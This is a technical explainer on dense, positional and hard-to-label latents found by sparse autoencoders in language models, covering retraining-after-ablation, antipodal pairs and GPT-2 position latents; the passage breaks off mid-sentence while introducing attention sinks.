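# Dense, positional and hard-to-label latents found by sparse autoencoders

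## Sparse autoencoders, dense latents and the rival explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person could put into words, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Many latents seem to do so. Others fire on a tenth or more of everything the model processes, track structural details such as position in the text, or respond to passages with nothing obvious in common. Researchers disagree about whether these harder-to-explain latents are quantities that the language model computes and uses or artifacts of the SAE's training.

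### Tokens, the residual stream and crowded neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector after layer ten is the original plus the outputs of those ten layers. This running total is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the channel that the model's components share, where attention blocks mostly move information from one token's position to another and blocks of neurons transform it at each position separately.

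Reading a model neuron by neuron would be the obvious approach, and it mostly fails. In one small language model Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions to store them in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it with a tiny network that had to squeeze five properties into two dimensions. When the properties were present all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it packed in more of them at narrower angles. The price of packing is interference, since one active property then looks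 like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare properties seldom collide, so the price is low. (Neurons with several meanings do not prove superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out. A neuron can pick up several meanings even in a network with neurons to spare.)

Superposition only works for features that are usually absent. A feature present on every third token would constantly interfere with its neighbours, so frequent features may need their own directions with less interference, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The theory that motivates SAEs therefore allows for quantities that are active nearly everywhere, but SAEs assume sparsity and were not designed to describe them.

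### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for every latent, and the decoder adds the latents back up. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the model's vector for one token, and f(x) is a list of activations, one per latent. The latents far outnumber the entries of x. The function σ sets most activations to zero and never outputs a negative value. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The latent adds this vector, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction x̂. Because activations cannot be negative, representing a quantity that can be positive or negative along one direction requires two latents with opposite decoder directions, called an antipodal pair.

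Training adjusts the weights and biases to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents at once, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Some sparsity pressure is essential because, with more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of latents give the same vector, and sparsity picks one of them.

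SAEs enforce sparsity in different ways. L1 SAEs set S to the sum of the activations, so each active latent adds to the penalty in proportion to its strength. This also shrinks all activations towards zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalise the number of latents above their thresholds. Each active latent adds the same amount to the penalty on a token, whether it fires on every token or on one in a million.

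The loss does not depend on what a latent means or on what the language model does with x afterwards. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for each possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular latent matches something in the model.

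### Counting how often a latent fires

A latent's activation frequency, or density, is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured it over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. The frequencies of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on 100/16,384, or about 0.6%, of tokens. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens fires about 49 times as often, but it contributes only 0.3 to the L0 of 100, so a handful of such latents adds little to L0.

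In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense when its frequency exceeds 10%, which has become the usual threshold by convention. In the SAE above, 10% is 16 times the mean frequency. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and the same L0, it is 131 times the mean, so a latent must be a more extreme outlier to count as dense in the larger dictionary.

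### How a latent gets its label

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. That is too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model writes the descriptions instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens that contained at least one activation, marked the tokens where the latent fired and listed the activation strengths. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then wrote a short description of what the passages had in common.

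To score a label, researchers give it to a language model without the activations and test how well the model guesses where the latent fires. In the older method, simulation, the model guesses the latent's activation strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the true values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored labels this way on the same passages used to generate them, which inflates the score of a label that fits only those passages. Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model decides whether a passage contains an activation. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on the marked tokens.

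The yes-or-no score is the share of correct answers, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

where y is 1 if the latent really fires in passage m and 0 if it does not, and ŷ is the scorer's guess. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which applies the recipe to neurons, uses 20 fresh passages per neuron, ten active and ten silent. Guessing then earns 0.5, and a label that sorts 17 of the 20 correctly earns 0.85. A high score can still hide a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every "stop" scores well.

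This procedure fails on dense latents in several ways. Forty snippets from forty kinds of text may have nothing in common except being text, in which case the label either describes a coincidence of the sample or is so general that it excludes nothing. The choice of snippets also matters. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations are specific but fail on the other activations, while labels based on snippets from the whole range can be too broad to mean much.

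Detection scoring also needs passages in which the latent never fires, and a dense latent has few of them. If a latent fired on 30% of tokens, independently from token to token, only about one 32-token passage in 90,000 would contain no activation, compared with 82% of passages for the average latent in the worked example. Real activations cluster, so the true contrast is smaller. If the score instead uses the natural mix of passages, "any text" is an excellent prediction for a latent that fires almost everywhere. Gao and colleagues concede that their own on-or-off measure makes very dense latents trivially easy to explain.

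### Four readings of a hard latent

A latent that fires on a third of all tokens, and whose label scores no better than chance, may still track a **named variable**, meaning a quantity that the language model represents and uses and that people already have a word for. One example is whether the current token is inside brackets. Brackets appear in code, footnotes and recipes, so the snippets would look unrelated, and the opening bracket may be well outside a 32-token window.

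A latent may also follow a **nameless variable**, one that the model uses just as much but that matches no human concept. Whether this is possible depends partly on how "concept" is defined. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts by their descriptions in natural language, which rules out nameless ones. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and say that it need not have a natural human description. The second definition is more useful here because a network trained to predict text need not divide the world up the way English does, and a definition should not settle whether it does before anyone has looked.

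Another explanation is that the latent is an **arbitrary cut** through something real. Suppose the model stores two related quantities in a plane. Any two directions in the plane that do not lie on one line can reconstruct every point in it. The SAE may learn one such pair, another pair, or a dozen overlapping directions, depending on sparsity and chance. The model does use the plane, which is a subspace (the set of all vectors that a given group of directions can produce), but the individual latents within it are arbitrary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, which may be the category the model relies on. Barez and colleagues discuss the general problem as one of identifiability. When dictionary directions are far from perpendicular, different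 sparse sums can produce the same vector, and the data cannot be used to determine which sum is correct.

The most pessimistic explanation is that the latent is a pure **artefact** of how the SAE was trained and corresponds to nothing the model uses. An SAE could reduce its average error slightly across many tokens by using a latent to represent variation that no later layer depends on. When Bricken and colleagues chose their method, they had a related worry that more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms might use the activations to recover features that the model itself cannot access.

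Real cases can mix these explanations. In a toy illustration, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show a latent whose input to the activation function is high when its feature is present and low, though not always negative, when the feature is absent. With a threshold at zero, the latent also fires on many tokens where the feature is absent. Much of its density would then be an artefact of the threshold, even though its direction is real.

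### Three senses of "unlabelled"

Some latents are unlabelled because nobody has looked at them. People inspect only a small fraction of any large dictionary. In *Jumping Ahead*, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs that together held over ten million. Automatic labelling is cheap, at about 200 dollars per million latents in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, but a label that scores poorly should be the start of an investigation.

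Labelling a latent from the texts on which it fires can miss what it does. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model write words related to reputation. This effect is easy to recognise in the model's output, but the texts on which the latent fires have no simple description, and its label earned a detection score of only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues also expected their 32-token snippets to miss latents that depend on longer stretches of text. The snippets also don't show how far into a document they appeared.

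Some latents may be hard to label because no human concept fits them. This explanation gets the most attention, but it is by far the hardest to establish, because a badly aimed search would also fail to find a label. It becomes more plausible only as better-aimed searches fail too. Even then, the latent could instead be an arbitrary slice of a region that people can name, which can be just as hard to describe as a variable with no name.

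### What each reading predicts

Four kinds of experiment can help to tell the readings apart.

| Reading | Retraining with a new seed | SAE on an untrained network | Intervening on the model | Retraining after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named variable | The same latent returns | No such latent, unless the input alone supplies it | A specific change that fits the name | Dense latents vanish along with their subspace |
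| Nameless variable | The same latent returns | No such latent, with the same exception | A repeatable change that is hard to describe | Dense latents vanish along with their subspace |
| Arbitrary cut | The same subspace returns, divided differently | No such subspace, with the same exception | Partial or mixed effects from one latent, clearer ones from the whole subspace | Dense latents vanish along with their subspace |
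| Artefact | Accidents of one run disappear; products of the loss return | Similar latents can appear | No more effect than a random direction | New dense latents form elsewhere |

If a latent marks a real unit in the model, a second SAE that differs only in its seed, the random starting point of training, should contain a latent with nearly the same decoder direction. However, a dictionary with too few latents may pick up a real variable in one run and miss it in the next, and an artifact of the loss function will appear in every run because they all use the same loss function. Comparing whole subspaces as well as single latents would reveal cases where the SAEs find the same subspace but divide it into latents arbitrarily.

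An untrained network has learned nothing, so whatever an SAE finds in it cannot be a learned variable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings (the vectors with which tokens start out), and another randomised those too. A third version used the models from before training began. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise for every token, so that no word had the same vector twice and labels should do no better than chance. Text has structure of its own, however, which random layers may pass along. A latent for a single common word could appear in a random network and still match something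 that the trained model uses. The comparison therefore shows which latents can arise without learning, but these are not necessarily artefacts.

Of the four, only intervention gives direct evidence about whether the model uses a latent. Ablation removes a direction from the activations, while steering adds one as the model writes, and the experimenter observes how the output changes. Barez and colleagues list three things to check: whether removing the latent removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect matches the proposed concept and nothing else. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a model, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predicted probabilities.

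Retraining after ablation tests where the density comes from. Sun and colleagues erase the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations, then train a new SAE on what remains. For comparison, they repeat the procedure with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. If the training procedure itself produces dense latents, new ones should appear even after the dense subspace is erased. The new SAE should have few or none if the density was in the erased directions. The test can therefore separate the artefact explanation from the other three, but it cannot distinguish among those three, because each of them places the dense signal in the model's own activations.

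## Retraining an autoencoder after removing Gemma 2 2B's dense directions

Sun and colleagues ran the test of retraining after ablation on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. Their study builds on two shorter workshop papers. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* contains a first version of the test and compares SAEs that differ only in their random seeds. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) examines how the directions of dense latents relate to one another. All three papers conclude that dense latents reflect something in the language model. Other researchers were already trying to eliminate such latents through training, which would be a mistake if the latents carry signals from the model itself.

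### Erasing the dense subspace at layer 25

The experiment starts with a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25, the model's last. Sun and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens of web text and measured how often each latent fired over 100 million tokens from a different web collection. To erase the subspace spanned by the dense latents, they set the part of each activation vector inside it to zero:

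$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the dense subspace, so QQᵀx is the part of x in that subspace. They trained a second SAE on x′ and a third on control activations, from which they had removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the whole experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without access to the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. Sun and colleagues say it learned virtually none, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports no new ones. This suggests that the density comes from the activations.

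The control has a weakness, though. It matches the number of latents removed, and dense latents are active so much more often that their subspace probably carries a larger share of the variation in the activations. Removing ordinary directions with the same total variance would have been a stricter comparison. (In terms of dimensions the control was probably the harsher of the two. Many dense latents come in opposite pairs, and a hundred latents in fifty such pairs span only fifty dimensions, while a hundred unrelated latents span a hundred.)

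SAE settings can also create dense latents. Gao and colleagues had found this with GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Their TopK SAEs started to develop many dense latents when k, the number of latents allowed per token, reached 256, and the effect was much stronger at 512. When k is that close to 768, an SAE can do nearly as well by learning the k directions that explain the most variance and using them on every token. If k had been too large in the Gemma SAEs, the SAE trained after the dense directions were removed should have learned new dense latents for the directions with the next most variance. It didn't, which suggests that the size of k was not the cause.

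Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps. This rules out the idea that dense latents are leftovers that longer training would remove. It is little evidence for or against a systematic bias in the loss, which would act throughout training and could produce the same plateau.

### Two latents for one line

Suppose that the model stores a quantity v along a direction d, and that v is +2, −1, +0.5 and −3 on four successive tokens. A latent with decoder direction d can reproduce only the first and third values, and its antipodal partner, with direction −d, supplies the other two:

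| Token | v | Latent with direction d | Latent with direction −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

Each latent fires on half of the tokens, and the two never fire together. Real SAEs also leave out small values. If v follows a bell curve around zero and the SAE ignores values within half a standard deviation of zero, each latent fires on about 31% of tokens. This falls to 16% with a cutoff of one standard deviation and 10% with a cutoff of about 1.28. A signed variable that is never switched off can therefore produce latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, the range Sun and colleagues give for the dense latents in earlier studies.

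To find such pairs they gave each latent i an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \text{sim}\big(W_{enc}^{(i)}, W_{enc}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \text{sim}\big(W_{dec}^{(i)}, W_{dec}^{(j)}\big)$$

The cosine similarity, sim, is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula multiplies the encoder and decoder similarities between latent i and every other latent, and keeps the largest product. If latent i and its nearest opposite have an encoder similarity of −0.96 and a decoder similarity of −0.98, the score is 0.94. For two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, the cosine is typically around 0.02 in size, so the product is close to zero. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, because both similarities would be close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for such duplicates and found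 none.

The score rises strongly with activation frequency. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appears in a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so it does not depend on one method of enforcing sparsity. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token, as in the table above.

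The line may belong to the model, but it is split into two latents because the SAE does not allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes allowing them. Its SAE keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can cover both ends of a line. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested this change and found that it cut reconstruction error by around 30 to 40% on synthetic data but increased it on both of the real models tested. The increase contradicts the earlier results for the method, and the later paper suggests differences in training as a possible reason. Allowing negative activations would not remove the density, because the single latent in the example would fire on all four tokens.

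Pairing also makes automatic labelling harder. A labelling model given examples from one latent of a pair gets only tokens on which v is above its midpoint. The contrasting tokens, which would show what v measures, are in the other latent's examples.

### The same subspace, cut up differently

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that a second SAE trained with a new seed finds nearly the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. We would expect this if SAEs divide the subspace into latents arbitrarily. A small calculation shows why sparsity doesn't determine the latents' directions.

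Suppose two independent quantities, a and b, are stored at right angles in a plane, and each is present on 5% of tokens. An SAE with latents along the two true directions uses 0.1 active latents per token on average. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, both are needed whenever a or b is present, and the average rises to 0.195. The sparsity pressure therefore favours the true directions by almost two to one. If a and b instead vary on every token, the SAE uses two active latents per token with or without the rotation. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so which directions the SAE learns can depend on the random seed.

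A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about suppressing these latents with a penalty, raised the same possibility and warned that splitting frequent latents into rarer ones could then move the autoencoder away from the model's own features even as the labels improved. Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their dense latents may span the true dense quantities without lining up with them. They saw possible signs of this in their position latents, where it is hard to separate latents that track the distance from the last full stop from those that track the distance from the last line break.

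This result weakens the claim that dense latents are features. The evidence supports the existence of a dense subspace in the model's activations, but a typical dense latent is better described as an arbitrary direction in that subspace. Some dense latents may line up with a variable that the model uses, but identifying them requires separate evidence.

### The direction of greatest variance

The first principal component of the activations, which can be found without an SAE, is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Training an SAE to minimise squared error encourages it to cover the leading components, because leaving them out would add the most error. Dense latents might do no more than represent these components.

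Only some dense latents closely follow the main directions of variance. At layer after layer, Sun and colleagues found an antipodal pair of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.75 to the first principal component. A cosine of 0.75 means that about 56% of a latent's squared length lies along the component, so the match can be loose. Other dense latents had little of their length in the first component, or even in the first five together. At layer 12, changing the dictionary size or the average number of active latents neither removed the matching latents nor added many more. Nobody has a good description of what these latents respond to, and they fit none of the study's other classes. Stolfo and colleagues had earlier made the broader claim that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance.

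A different experiment on the same model gives some support to the broader claim. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a second path next to the SAE, a linear map limited to 24 dimensions. This path has no sparsity constraint, so it can carry signals that are always on without using any latents. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, adding it cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The part of the activations it absorbed matched the top principal components and a few individual dimensions with unusually large values. The two findings can both hold, since a latent may lie mostly outside the first five components and still lie within the first 24.

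Deng and colleagues also measured how removing the absorbed part affects the model, which retraining an SAE cannot show. The absorbed part takes up only about 1% of the 2,304 dimensions, but removing it multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span a nearly identical subspace, multiplied the loss by only 2.8, so variance alone does not explain the damage. Removing the absorbed part also reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance.

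This is the best evidence here that the model depends on its dense directions. But the experiment removed 24 dimensions together, so it doesn't show whether any single dense latent corresponds to a quantity that later layers read.

### From the first layer to the last

For the other layers, Sun and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma 2 models. They took one JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents per layer and counted the latents above frequency thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. In layers 0 to 4, the number of latents occasionally jumps at the 5% and 10% thresholds, but not at 20% or 30%. Most of the extra latents are related to word classes, and they attribute the jumps to chance differences between SAE training runs. The share of dense latents is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 at every threshold, then rises in the last two layers.

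Even if the count stays steady, the directions could change completely between layers. To check, they measured the principal angles between the dense subspaces of each pair of layers. This procedure finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and records the angle between them. It then repeats the search among the directions at right angles to those already used. The angles are all 0 degrees if the subspaces coincide and all 90 degrees if they are orthogonal. Using the median angle for latents above 20% density, they found one shared subspace in layers 0 to 4, another in layers 10 to 22, and a marked break in the last few layers. A 10% threshold gave the same grouping with less overlap.

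Researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, so finding the same subspace across a dozen layers is somewhat like finding it again with new seeds. The results from different layers are not fully independent, though, because each layer adds to the residual stream and a strong signal from layer 10 can persist to layer 22.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues drew 100 random non-dense latents from each layer and found median angles near 90 degrees. The overlap is therefore not automatic, but this doesn't show that sparse latents are less stable than dense ones. Even if every sparse latent in one layer had an exact counterpart in the next, two random draws of 100 from 16,384 would contain fewer than one matching pair on average.

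The types of dense latent also change with depth. Latents that track position and word class are prominent in the early layers, the middle layers have latents whose subject seems to depend on the text, and the last layers have latents tied to the first letter of the next token or to the model's confidence. The retraining experiment used layer 25, where the dense subspace differs from that of the middle layers, so its result may not hold there, although Deng and colleagues' work at layer 12 suggests that it does.

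### Density without a dense variable

Sun and colleagues infer from the retraining experiment that the model contains intrinsically dense features. The experiment shows that the cause of the density is in the activations, but a direction can be used often without carrying any single quantity that is active all the time.

The retraining test would give the same result whether the model stores one dense variable along a direction d or many sparse features whose directions all lean slightly towards d. For example, if fifty unrelated features are each present on 1% of tokens, the chance that at least one is present on a given token is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The activations then have a component along d on 39% of tokens, and an SAE without enough latents to represent all fifty features might place a single latent along d, or an antipodal pair if some of the features lean the other way. In both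 cases, the dense latent will not come back when the SAE is retrained with d erased.

Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, and they call distinguishing these from truly dense features an open challenge. A larger dictionary should help, because an SAE with room for all fifty features is less likely to combine them into one latent. Dense latents remained when the dictionary size doubled from 16,384 to 32,768, but with superposition the number of sparse features may be far larger than either figure.

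Work by Deng and colleagues partly checks whether the dense component is the sum of a manageable number of sparse features. If it were, removing the matching sparse latents should do about as much harm as removing the component itself. Removing the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the component raised the loss 2.9-fold, compared with 7.5-fold for removing the component. Removing 2,048 latents related to topic left topic classification almost unchanged. This counts against a simple sum. However, Deng and colleagues interpret the result as redundancy, with the same information spread over many latents, and a large enough collection of sparse features might behave the same way.

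Sun and colleagues tried to interpret the dense latents mainly using JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with a single dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer. They say they explained less than half of them. Even that count is generous, because a latent counts as explained if it passes a cutoff on any one of six automated tests. One of these tests measures similarity to the first principal component, which shows a latent's direction but not what it tracks.

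Some of the unexplained latents may still have simple descriptions. For example, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions dense latents that fire on numeric data, which none of the six tests checks for. Others could be mixtures of two quantities that the tests would detect separately. If so, rotating the directions within the dense subspace would be more useful than searching for new labels.

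## Position in the text: GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Position in the text is a useful first case because, in one older model, we know in advance what an SAE ought to find. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary and another for each of 1,024 positions. Its input at each place in the text is their sum:

$$x = t(\text{token}) + p(\text{position})$$

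At this point the residual stream contains only token and position embeddings, so an ideal dictionary would have latents for tokens and latents for positions, but none that mix the two. Most newer language models don't add position vectors, so the GPT-2 results are now mainly of historical interest for language models. They are still one of the cleanest tests of how an SAE handles a variable known to be present.

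### Fifty bumps at GPT-2's input

One SAE for this input has 24,576 latents and learned from passages of 128 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 6.4 million combinations of token and position, few enough to check exhaustively. The position score of latent i is its average activation over all tokens, taken at the position where that average is highest:

$$p_i = \max_{\text{pos}}\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{tok}}\, f_i(\text{tok}, \text{pos})$$

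A latent that fires at position 40 whatever the token gets a high score, while a latent for the word "river" scores close to zero because it is inactive on almost the whole vocabulary. Only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, score highly. Their activations barely change with the token, and the token latents barely respond to position, so the SAE separated positional information from token information almost completely.

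Each position latent's activity forms a single bump because its value before the activation function follows something close to a sine wave across positions, with only one crest above zero within the 128 positions. Most bumps cover a range of neighbouring positions, but each of the first few positions has one or more latents of its own. This difference arises because GPT-2's position vectors are further apart for early positions and nearly identical for later neighbours.

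Whether such a latent counts as dense depends on the passage length researchers choose. A latent active at 13 consecutive positions covers 10% of a 128-token passage but only 1.3% of a 1,024-token passage.

The bumps make sense given the shape of the position vectors, which lie along a helix. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) plots the averaged activations of GPT-2 Large along six principal components and finds a clear positional pattern in every pair of them. A circle in a plane shows why sparsity divides a curve like this among many latents. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reproduce every point on the circle, but nearly every point needs two of them. Twenty latents spaced evenly around the circle can approximate each point with just one. The nearest latent is never more than 9 degrees away, so the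 error is at most 2.4% of the squared length. If an SAE has latents to spare and a limit on how many it can use at once, training will favor the twenty-latent solution.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If an SAE reconstructs accurately but can use no more latents than there are dimensions in which the activations vary locally, some neighbouring points must activate different sets of latents. So position is a real variable in GPT-2, but the boundaries between the 50 latents are arbitrary. A larger dictionary would probably divide the same curve into smaller pieces.

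### Does the model use what these latents represent?

An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at that token and earlier ones, and reads most from the tokens whose keys match best. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a write-up of a two-week project, trained SAEs on the queries and keys of heads that attend to the previous token. In a small two-layer model, an SAE with 256 latents learned ones for more than 120 of 128 positions. The query latent for position 40 matched the key latent for position 39, as expected for a head that attends to the previous token. In GPT-2 small, each latent was spread over 10 to 20 positions, and changing the dictionary size from 128 to 16,384 didn't make them more specific. The queries and keys reconstructed by the SAEs still reproduced the head's attention pattern well in both models.

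The best causal evidence comes from image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and older designs add a position vector to each patch, as GPT-2 does to each token. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on four such models and found about 20 position latents among 3,840 in each. In the model they examined most closely, nearly all of these latents covered bands of one or two rows or columns, and together the bands tiled the image in order.

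Setting the 20 latents to zero in that model reduced a linear probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%. (A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations.) Zeroing a random set of 20 latents left accuracy at 99.1%. When Mannes and colleagues moved the position latents' values between patches without changing the image, the four models' accuracy at classifying images fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. Adding back the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct restored the probe's accuracy to between 57% and 93%, so the latents don't hold all of the position information.

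### What happens after the 128th token

GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, but the SAE with the 50 position latents was trained on only the first 128 position vectors. Beyond that point, its reconstruction error is worse than the error from substituting a random vector of similar length. Position latents fire at positions far outside their range, and token latents fire on the wrong tokens. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in a passage.

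The sum at the start of this section shows how this can happen. If e is a latent's encoder vector and b its bias, the input to its activation function is

$$e \cdot t + e \cdot p + b$$

Suppose that e·t is 5 for an arrow and 1 for "leep", and that b is −3. Over the first 128 positions, training has kept e·p between −0.5 and 0.5, so the latent fires on arrows and stays silent on "leep". Training put no constraint on the other 896 positions. If e·p happens to be 2.5 at position 600, the total for "leep" is 0.5 and the latent fires. (These numbers are invented, but the missing constraint is real.)

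So a label such as "positions 60 to 70" can be accurate on every passage of the training length and wrong on longer ones. GPT-2 itself represents position, but the misfiring comes from the SAE's training data. SAEs trained on Pythia models don't seem to break down this way. Pythia uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and adds no vector to the residual stream.

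### The recurring latents of layer 8

The position vectors still affect the later layers of GPT-2 small. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that the average activation of SAE latents oscillates along the passage at every layer, and that the oscillation disappears when the position vectors are zeroed or shuffled. By layer 8, however, attention has repeatedly mixed position with content, so the two are no longer cleanly separated as they were at the input.

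Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in a range of layer 8 SAEs that differed in size and training method. The same four kept turning up:

| Latent | Activation frequency | Where it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the passage | About 40% | More and more strongly as the passage goes on |
| Earlier in the passage | About 35% | More strongly towards the beginning, but not on the first token |
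| First token | About 30% | At a nearly fixed high value on the first token, and weakly on later tokens with no visible pattern |
| Repetition | About 20% | Strongly on runs of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves, and weakly on unrelated text |

These latents recur, so they are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. Their exact frequencies are less informative, since Gao and colleagues thought the first two would fire on even more tokens if the TopK rule did not suppress their lower values.

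It is also unclear whether the first two latents track position. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that the residual stream holds more features there. Lubana and colleagues found, in two language models, that activations vary along steadily more dimensions as position increases. A latent whose activation rises through a passage might therefore reflect how much context has built up rather than position. One could test this in GPT-2 by keeping the text fixed and changing only the position vectors, but Gao and colleagues report no such test on these latents.

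The first-token latent is easier to judge. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages, so the first token makes up only 1.6% of the text. The latent fires on 30% of tokens, so about 95% of its activations occur elsewhere. Its activation is typically between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and usually much lower on other tokens. Gao and colleagues conjecture that the weak activations are interference with the first token's direction. A threshold between the weak and strong values would make this an ordinary sparse latent, so its density looks like an artefact, although its direction is real.

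The first-token and repetition latents always seem to have an antipodal partner. The less dense latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjecture that the less dense latents are a failure of optimisation, and serve to cancel spurious activations of the denser ones.

Cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token. The pairs in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* never do. This is evidence against cancellation as a general explanation, and it fits the later view that a pair represents the two ends of one line. It doesn't rule out cancellation for GPT-2's first-token latent, where interference could plausibly cause spurious activity.

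### Why the first token is so unusual

In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. The usual explanation starts with the fact that a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when none of the tokens it can see is useful. Many heads put the spare weight on the first token, which every later token can see. Researchers call a token that collects attention in this way an attention sink.

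The first token is also the only one whose own attention has no choice, since it can see nothing but itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace what follows in Llama and Qwen models, two families of open language models:

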